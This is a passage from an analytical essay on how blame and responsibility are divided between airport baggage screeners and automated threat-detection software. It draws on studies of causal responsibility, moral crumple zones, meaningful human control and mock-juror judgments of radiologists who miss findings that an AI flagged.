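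It also credits the machine with decisions that the screener would have made anyway. If a screener recognises a gun unaided and the machine also marks it, their agreement lowers the screener's share of responsibility. Compliance has a similar weakness.

Blame depends on what a person knew and could have done. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't blame me* that moral responsibility usually requires a person to have contributed to the harm and to have understood the situation well enough. The operator's share concerns only the contribution to the harm.

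Blame also depends on a person's duties, which Douer and Meyer call role responsibility. A screener who clears every unmarked bag without looking and sends on every marked one has a causal share of 0, but has still neglected the duty to look for threats that the machine misses. An employer can also give someone a duty without the authority to carry it out.

A person's average share of responsibility does not help in judging a single mistake. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes two further measures for a single event: the person's share of the information behind the decision, and how reasonable the decision was given that information.

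Douer and Meyer give an example in which a machine raises an alarm that is 72% likely to be true on the machine's evidence alone. The person's own evidence points strongly the other way, and the combined evidence gives an 8% chance of a real target. The person dismisses the alarm, which turns out to be true. Douer and Meyer calculate that dismissing it was entirely reasonable.

The answer would be different at a checkpoint. The example treats a miss as only one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. With an 8% chance of a threat, a search is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm, and letting a bomb onto an aircraft would be far worse than that.

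This measure would be hard to apply after a real incident, because an investigator would have to know how strong the evidence seemed to the screener at the time.

Blame may also belong to whoever chose the arrangement. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) calculates a degree of blameworthiness by comparing one policy with another, such as letting a person make every decision. Its example is a system that decides alone when it is confident and passes uncertain cases to a person, much like image on alarm only. When a threat is in an image the screener was never shown, this comparison draws attention to the airport's choice of policy, in which the screener had no part.

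### Judging one's own share and someone else's

People who use a machine seem to have a fair idea of how much they contribute. In the experiments with rectangles, Douer and Meyer compared students' measured shares of responsibility with an ideal user's shares and with the students' own ratings. Students with a d′ of 1 took a 46% share when the machine's d′ was 2.3, although the ideal share was 12%. With a machine no better than themselves, they took 77%, close to the ideal 69%. Their ratings of their own contribution closely followed the measured shares.

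A second experiment, with 30 students, is more like explosives screening. One of its machines had the same d′ of 2.3 but a much lower alarm threshold, so it flagged 99.6% of the defective items and 65% of the intact ones. Only about half of its alarms were correct. The students' share of responsibility was 85% with this machine and 43% with one whose threshold suited the task. Setting a low threshold may therefore leave the operator with more of the decision and more opportunity for error.

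Observers are less sensitive to the machine's quality. In an experiment with 30 pairs of students, Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, had one student do the task while the other sat behind and watched. Both then rated, from 1 to 7, how much the first student had contributed to the decisions:

| | Less accurate machine | More accurate machine |
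|---|---|---|
| Rating by the student doing the task | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Rating by the observer | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Measured share | 81% | 49% |

Observers lowered their ratings less when the machine was better. A supervisor might likewise give a screener too much credit or blame for decisions that mostly followed a good machine. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about blame, because the observers did not rate the other student's contribution higher overall and the questions were about the use of the machine, not fault.

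In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) asked about fault more directly, at an Israeli dairy. A sensor there alerts the control room when a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. More than 99.9% of its alerts are correct, so always obeying them is the cheapest policy, and the operator's calculated share of responsibility is 0. The researchers described a case in which the operator obeyed a false alert and flushed detergent into a full container, ruining milk worth 10,000 shekels.

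A control-room operator thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility, but a shift supervisor, two managers and a production worker assigned that operator all or nearly all of it. Five opinions are weak evidence, but the supervisor reasonably pointed out that the operator could have called the colleague who had filled the container half an hour earlier. The model leaves out the option of asking a colleague, which screeners also have.

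### Responsibility gaps and people who absorb the blame

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap". It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. If its behaviour depends on what it has learned, its maker and operator may be unable to predict or control it, and there may be nobody who deserves blame for the harm it causes.

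The argument is somewhat convincing when applied to a checkpoint, because a screener with 15 seconds per image cannot work out why a neural network failed to mark a knife, and the developer may be unable to explain it later.

People can be responsible for a machine's misses without predicting each one. Regulators and airports accept detection software knowing that it will miss some threats, and they can measure how many in tests. The vendors that CASRA surveyed had ruled out learning during operation, so the software at the checkpoint should behave like the tested version. The responsibility gap is therefore much smaller than Matthias's argument suggests.

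A checkpoint may have too many candidates for blame, including the screener, the employer, the airport, the regulator and the manufacturer. Kiener (2025) calls this kind of situation "responsibility abundance", as cited in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026).

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more concerned that the wrong person would be blamed. In a 2019 article, she compared operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", an operator who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and its makers.

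A screener who clears a bag containing a bomb could easily end up in this position, even if the software marked the bomb. The software may have raised dozens of false alarms that day without showing how confident it was in any of them, and passengers were waiting. An investigator later sees the software's frame around the bomb and a record that the screener cleared the bag.

Research on cars supports Elish's concern. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants put most of the blame for a crash on the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid it.

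Elish's comparison with a crumple zone fits some screeners poorly, however. With on-screen alarm resolution, a screener can send any doubtful bag to secondary search, and so could have stopped a threat that the machine marked. Treating every such screener as a victim of the system would also excuse those who barely looked. The comparison is more convincing when an employer discourages searches to keep the queue moving, or makes a screener formally responsible for images that the software has hidden.

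### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (2025). It requires more than a person's presence. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a person who has to approve a machine's decisions may still lack control because they don't understand the system, can't monitor every relevant step, are too slow, or have come to rely on the machine too much. All four reasons could apply to a screener who has a few seconds per image.

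In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a philosophical account of meaningful human control, with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the morally relevant reasons in a situation. The second, tracing, requires that people can trace an outcome back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for its effects.

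In baggage screening, the main reasons to track are stopping dangerous items and not delaying or searching passengers needlessly. On-screen alarm resolution would track these reasons poorly if screeners often dismissed true alarms on explosives, because the checkpoint would fail to respond to strong evidence of a threat. Automatic referral might track them better, although it gives the screener less control. The person required for tracing could be the security manager who chose the alarm threshold, knew the miss rate and had the power to change it.

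On this account, even image on alarm only could be under meaningful control if someone understood what the unseen images might contain and answered for it. An advantage of the account is that it moves attention from the few seconds a screener spends on an image to decisions that people had months to consider.

The account is also most open to criticism here, because an airport could name a manager, declare the tracing condition satisfied and change nothing at the checkpoint. The conditions do not specify how well the manager must understand the software or how many missed threats would show that tracking had failed. Douer and Meyer complain that designers lack a way to measure meaningful control, and propose their causal share as a measure. The share is numerical, but a screener who picks bags at random has the highest share possible, so a high share is not enough to establish meaningful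 control.

### Whom people blame for a joint error

Radiologists are a useful comparison for screeners, because they also search images for rare targets with the help of software that marks suspicious areas. In a randomised study published in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in a hypothetical case. A radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and the descriptions varied what an AI system had found. AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, reports these results:

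| | Mock jurors who held the radiologist liable |
|---|---|
| Brain bleed, marked by the AI | 72.9% |
| Brain bleed, also missed by the AI | 50.0% |
| Brain bleed, marked by the AI, jurors told that half its alarms were false | 48.8% |
| Lung cancer, marked by the AI | 78.7% |
| Lung cancer, also missed by the AI | 63.5% |

More jurors held the radiologist liable if the AI had marked the abnormality, even though the radiologist made the same mistake in each version of a case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein adds that missing something the AI has found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

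Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong removed the extra blame in the brain-bleed case. An explosives alarm at a checkpoint is even less likely to be true than the alarms in that version. A screener who dismissed a true alarm might therefore benefit from evidence of the error rate, but much of the data on equipment performance is secret. Leniency would not always be justified, since even an alarm that is probably false can be worth a search.

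How carefully someone checked also affects blame. In a 2026 follow-up by Bernstein's group, the radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault for missing it after reading the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. A screener who looks twice at a marked object might likewise receive less blame, if the system records the second look. But a second look takes time, and according to AJMC (2026), researchers do not know whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

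The direction of these results probably applies to screeners who overrule an alarm, because anyone who reviews the case can see that the machine was right. The percentages probably do not apply, because a radiologist is a doctor with a duty to a particular patient and more time to study the image, while a screener's mistake could kill many people and cause much more anger. The study also does not cover automatic referral, under which the screener cannot clear a marked bag.

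In the United States, a judge, not a jury, decides claims against the government over a federal screener's negligence. Employers and regulators, who would decide about retraining or discipline, may know more than a juror about false alarms, but they could still judge with hindsight. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out and lay jurors can see it. A bomb in a stored X-ray image would look just as obvious with a red frame around it.

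Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame humans more than machines. Nyilasy and colleagues asked 1,801 people in four studies to consider a mistake by a two-member team at a bank. Participants assigned the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI system than when it was another person. They did so even when they imagined being that member. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI has less freedom to choose its actions.

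Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such preference in three studies with 628 participants. Participants put more blame on whichever had broken a rule or norm, human or machine, and blaming one reduced the blame on the other.

The two results may be compatible. Meier and colleagues described who had acted wrongly, while Nyilasy and colleagues left the cause of the mistake unclear. People may judge by conduct when they know what happened and blame the human when they don't. If so, a threat that both screener and machine missed would put the screener at more risk of unfair blame from the public than the radiology figures suggest. A clear record of what the software marked, how long the screener looked and what the procedure required would help prevent such blame.

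Faas and colleagues had 274 participants oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten emergencies. An AI system let them choose from six, four, two or only one of the possible actions, and in the last emergency the drone crashed whatever they did. Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others, although they could have refused that action. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly between participants with two, four or six actions.

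Automatic referral similarly leaves only one outcome for a marked bag, so screeners would probably feel less responsible for what happens to it. Feeling less responsible for needless searches seems reasonable, but it would be a problem if the feeling spread to unmarked bags, which screeners still have to judge. The drone experiment could not test for this spread because its participants had the same number of choices in every emergency.

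### Fear of blame

If reviewers judge screeners as the mock jurors judged radiologists, dismissing a true alarm would bring the most blame, and missing a threat that the machine also missed would bring less. The safest course for a worried screener would then be to agree with the machine. Fear of blame would increase compliance, so screeners would dismiss fewer alarms but make more needless searches. It could also increase reliance, because screeners would be blamed less for missing threats in unmarked bags, and perhaps lead to more omission errors.

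Radiology Business quotes a similar concern, that several biases give radiologists an incentive not to disagree with AI. US experiments suggest a similar incentive in treatment decisions. Lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting an AI system's advice, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). These studies show that an incentive exists, but they measured jurors' opinions rather than how physicians respond to the incentive.

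Fear can also lead people to dismiss automated alerts. Douer and Meyer describe bank employees who must decide whether a fraud alert is real and who worry about losing their supervisor's trust or their reputation. Because most of the alerts may be false, these worries can make employees less willing to act on them. A screener whose supervisor complains about every needless search has a similar reason to dismiss alarms. The effect of fear therefore depends on which mistakes the employer notices. Needless searches happen every day in front of colleagues and passengers, while most missed threats are never discovered.

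Surveys show that some medical staff worry about being held responsible for AI errors. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combined four surveys and estimated that 38% of respondents were concerned about accountability for misdiagnosis, with an uncertainty range of 9% to 73%. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for an AI system's errors and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Neither result shows whether worried staff follow the software more or less.

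Accountability may also make people more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students in a simulated flight task made fewer errors caused by a faulty automated aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that employers should hold screeners accountable for the overall quality of their decisions, counting the alarms they correctly dismiss as well as those they wrongly overrule.

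The experiments with certified screeners cannot show which effect is strongest at a checkpoint. Screeners in those studies often dismissed true alarms on explosives, but their mistakes could not let a bomb through or delay passengers. At work, they might follow more of these alarms for fear of missing a bomb, or fewer because of pressure from the queue.

An airport could test whether fear of blame makes screeners follow alarms by using projected threats that carry realistic alarms. It could tell one randomly chosen group of screeners that they would have to explain any true alarm they dismissed, and another that they would also have to explain needless searches. If it does, the first group should follow more alarms, both true and false. The airport would also need to compare how many unmarked threats each group missed, since a screener who is anxious about alarms may pay less attention to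 the rest of the image.
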